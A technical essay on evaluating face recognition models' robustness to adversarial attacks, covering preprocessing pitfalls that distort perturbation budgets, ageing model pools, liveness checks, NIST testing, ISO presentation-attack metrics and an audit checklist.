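CALFW and CPLFW reuse people and many photographs from LFW, and IJB-C extends IJB-B, so the seven real benchmarks form about four separate groups. They agree with one another partly because they share data. The two best synthetic sets came close to the same level of agreement without sharing any photographs, which is stronger evidence for them than a comparison with unrelated real sets would have been.

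This study didn't test its 24 models' robustness to attack, and accuracy doesn't rank models by robustness. Generated faces may also have finer or smoother texture than camera images, which could change how large a perturbation an attack needs. Running one white-box attack on about ten models, with both LFW and Vec2Face pairs, would show whether the ranking by minimum perturbation also carries over from one to the other.

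Synthetic sets have some of the same problems as real ones. Developers generally train the generators on photographs of real people. Access is also uneven. The Luxembourg group had to write to MorphFace's creators for a copy and fill in request forms for two other sets. Anyone who built a benchmark on MorphFace would need permission to share the images.

### How preparation changes the budget

Two people can load the same checkpoint and still test different systems, because the weights don't determine how the software crops, scales and colours the photograph. This may be why two groups obtained such different clean accuracies for the RobFR model that combines TRADES with ArcFace.

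Pixel scaling can halve an attack's perturbation budget without the tester noticing. Many models expect pixel values between −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, a range twice as wide. If a tester applies a budget of 16/255 on the wider scale, the attack can change each pixel by only 8 steps (16/255 × 127.5) instead of the 16 a reader would expect. RobFR's PGD-AT model has a median dodging perturbation of 10.34 under the basic iterative method. The attack would therefore reverse more than half of the decisions at a true budget of 16 but fewer than half at 8, so the mistake would make the defence look successful.

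Resizing also affects how much of an attacker's change reaches the model. When software shrinks an image to half its width and height by averaging each block of four pixels, a checkerboard pattern of +8 and −8 cancels to zero, so the model receives an unaltered face even though the attacker used the full budget. A smooth pattern passes through almost unchanged. Two benchmarks that both allow 8 steps therefore test different things if the limit applies to the uploaded photograph in one and to the model's input in the other.

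The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation also depends on the number of pixels. A root-mean-square change of 4 steps per value over a 112 × 112 crop has an ℓ2 norm of 776. Over a 160 × 160 input, like that of the FaceNet model in Parlayıcı and colleagues' tests, the same norm allows a root-mean-square change of only 2.8 steps per value.

*Delving into the Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition* avoids some of this confusion. Each RobFR model resizes the image and scales its pixel values itself, so the attacker alters the same kind of aligned crop for every model, and the perturbation budget is measured in ordinary pixel values. However, a model with a larger input receives an enlarged, and therefore coarser, version of the adversarial pattern. The benchmark compares complete models, including their resizing, which is what most users want, but it can't separate the network's effect on robustness from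 that of the resizing.

Colour order is easy to get wrong because OpenCV, a widely used image library, loads images as blue, green, red, while many models expect red, green, blue. Swapping red and blue leaves the shape of the face intact, so accuracy on LFW may drop too little for anyone to notice the mistake. The attack still runs normally, but it is tested on a model receiving the wrong input, a setup nobody would deploy.

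A tester can catch most of these errors by comparing clean accuracy with the published figure. Judging by the repeated run of RobFR's models, a difference of more than about 0.2 points on LFW needs explaining. A harder set such as CPLFW is more sensitive because models score well below 100% on it. Clean accuracy can't reveal a wrongly scaled attack budget, because it is measured without an attack. To check the budget, the tester should save the altered image as ordinary pixel values, subtract the original, and confirm that the largest difference equals the stated budget.

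Repositories could make it easier to match a model's preprocessing by publishing a few sample photographs with their embeddings. If a user's embeddings agree with the published ones to several decimal places, the user has the right crop, scale and colour order.

### When a pool grows old

RobFR's paper has not changed since its revision of September 2021. Five years later, the Luxembourg pool looks quite different.

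| | RobFR, undefended | Luxembourg pool, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 15 | 24 |
| Convolutional networks | 15 | 15 |
| Vision transformers | 0 | 9 |
| Models trained only on synthetic faces | None listed | 7 |
| Main aim | Resistance to attack | Ranking on clean photographs |

The difference in age probably matters, since Parlayıcı and colleagues' transfer attacks succeeded less often on newer models than on the four that most papers use. A pool of older models can therefore overstate the danger to current systems, or understate it if an attack works on transformers for reasons that tests on convolutional networks would not reveal.

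An old checkpoint is still useful as a surrogate, since attackers can download it too, and as a fixed reference for comparing results from different years. But it is a poor basis for a claim such as "face recognition models resist this attack".

Model weights can outlast the software needed to run them. FaceX-Zoo (Wang et al., 2021) describes InsightFace as written mainly in MXNet, a machine learning framework that the Apache Software Foundation retired in 2023. Using weights in MXNet's format now requires an old installation of MXNet or converting the weights to another format, and conversion can change the results. A newer format doesn't guarantee a working model either, as the loading errors with CVLFace's transformer showed.

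The date of a repository's last update is therefore a weak sign of its condition. A finished benchmark may need no changes for years, and an active project may replace its weights without notice. The date of the last successful run by an outsider is a better sign. Kim and colleagues ran four of RobFR's adversarially trained checkpoints for their 2025 work, although the low accuracies they obtained show that a model can load without reproducing the original results.

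Anyone starting a new comparison should try the downloads on a clean computer, record the checksums and exact code version, and keep a private copy where the licence allows it. If the repository has no licence, copying or redistributing the files generally requires the copyright holder's permission, even when they are free to download.

### Deployed systems have more than one gate

A commercial product usually adds other checks to the recognition model. It may reject blurred or badly lit photographs, look for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, and limit the number of attempts. Its model is also private. *WebFace260M* contrasts public collections with company data, such as the 500 million faces of ten million people that Facebook used for training. That is more than 80 times the number of images in MS1MV2.

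An attack on such a product has to pass every check. Suppose a share A of attempts pass the liveness check and a share R match the victim. Without knowing how the two are related, the share that does both lies between

max(0, A + R − 1) and min(A, R)

If a printed photograph passes the liveness check in 2% of attempts and matches the victim in 99%, the attack works in 1% to 2% of attempts, and the recognition model's robustness hardly matters. If a live attacker wearing patterned glasses passes the liveness check in 90% of attempts and matches the victim in 60%, the attack works in 50% to 60% of attempts. The liveness check rarely stops this attacker because it is designed to detect fake faces, and the attacker's face is real. A benchmark of the recognition model is therefore more informative about the second attack. These figures are invented, but the bounds can be calculated the same way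 for any pair of rates.

### What NIST measures

NIST's face recognition evaluations reflect deployed systems more closely than a pool of public checkpoints can. Developers submit compiled software, so companies can take part without revealing their weights. NIST runs the software on photographs that the developers don't have, including ones from visa, border and police records, and reports how often the software rejects two photographs of the same person at a fixed false match rate. This follows the usual practice for security systems of limiting false matches first and then reducing false rejections, which Borsukiewicz and colleagues trace to the standard ISO/IEC 19795-1.

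The hidden photographs make it difficult to train on the test, and there are enough of them to allow much stricter thresholds than LFW does. But the main evaluations use ordinary photographs, not images altered to attack each algorithm, so a high place in NIST's tables shows that a system is accurate but doesn't directly measure its minimum perturbation. NIST has separately evaluated software that developers submit for detecting morphs and presentation attacks.

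NIST also tests the software apart from the finished product, where a phone's infrared sensor, an airport's lighting or an operator's habit of allowing five attempts can change the outcome. Biometric Update's *Synthetic face datasets show potential for biometrics benchmarking* similarly says that generated faces don't replace tests with the intended users, cameras, environments and security conditions.

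### What a presentation-attack test measures

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing whether a biometric system detects presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor a fake or altered biometric feature, such as a printed photograph or a silicone mask. It uses two main error rates:

APCER = attack presentations of one kind that the check classifies as genuine / all attack presentations of that kind

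BPCER = genuine presentations that the check classifies as attacks / all genuine presentations

The names stand for attack presentation classification error rate and bona fide presentation classification error rate. Testers calculate the first separately for each kind of attack, because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a check catches all of 100 printed photographs but misses 40 of 100 masks, it misses 20% of attacks on average but 40% of masks. The standard also defines a measure for complete systems, the share of impostor attacks that end in a match, which covers the liveness check and the recognition model together.

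The standard specifies how to measure these rates but doesn't set a pass mark. A certificate based on it means little without the list of attacks, the effort that went into them, and the number of attempts. Zero successes in 150 independent attempts are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 2%. Repeated attempts with the same mask and the same person aren't independent, so the uncertainty is larger.

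Presentation-attack tests also leave out attackers who bypass the camera by feeding an altered file directly into the software. The bounded noise in RobFR is this kind of attack, so passing a presentation-attack test provides no evidence of robustness to it. Adversarial glasses and face paint are visible to the camera, so a test can cover them if the laboratory includes them. However, a laboratory without access to the model can't compute the strongest pattern against it, and may report a low attack success rate because it tried a weak one.

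### An audit checklist for a borrowed pool

The checks below go roughly from least to most demanding. The last column gives the conclusion to avoid if a check fails or nobody has done it.

| Check | How to do it | Conclusion to avoid otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Same files | Record the checksum, the source and the code version of every checkpoint | That two papers tested the same model |
| Permission | Read the licences for code, weights and data separately | That a free download allows commercial use |
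| Working preparation | Reproduce the published clean accuracy on LFW and a harder set, and compare sample embeddings where available | That a low score reflects the model |
| True budget | Subtract the original from the saved altered image and measure the difference in ordinary pixel values | That two tests allowed the same change |
| Duplicates and descendants | Compare the embeddings of about 100 photographs across every pair of models | That a transfer result involves two separate models |
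| Families | List the backbone, loss, training set and code base, then repeat the analysis without each family | That a pattern holds for face recognition models in general |
| Shared people | Compare training and test identities by name and by embedding, and have someone inspect the candidates | That the score applies to strangers |
| Synthetic test faces | Attack several models on both real and synthetic pairs and compare the rankings | That agreement on accuracy extends to robustness |
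| Age | Add a few recent models, including transformers, that played no part in developing the attack | That the result describes current systems |
| Distance from use | Test the finished product with its own camera, liveness check, threshold and attempt limit | That a robust checkpoint makes a secure product |
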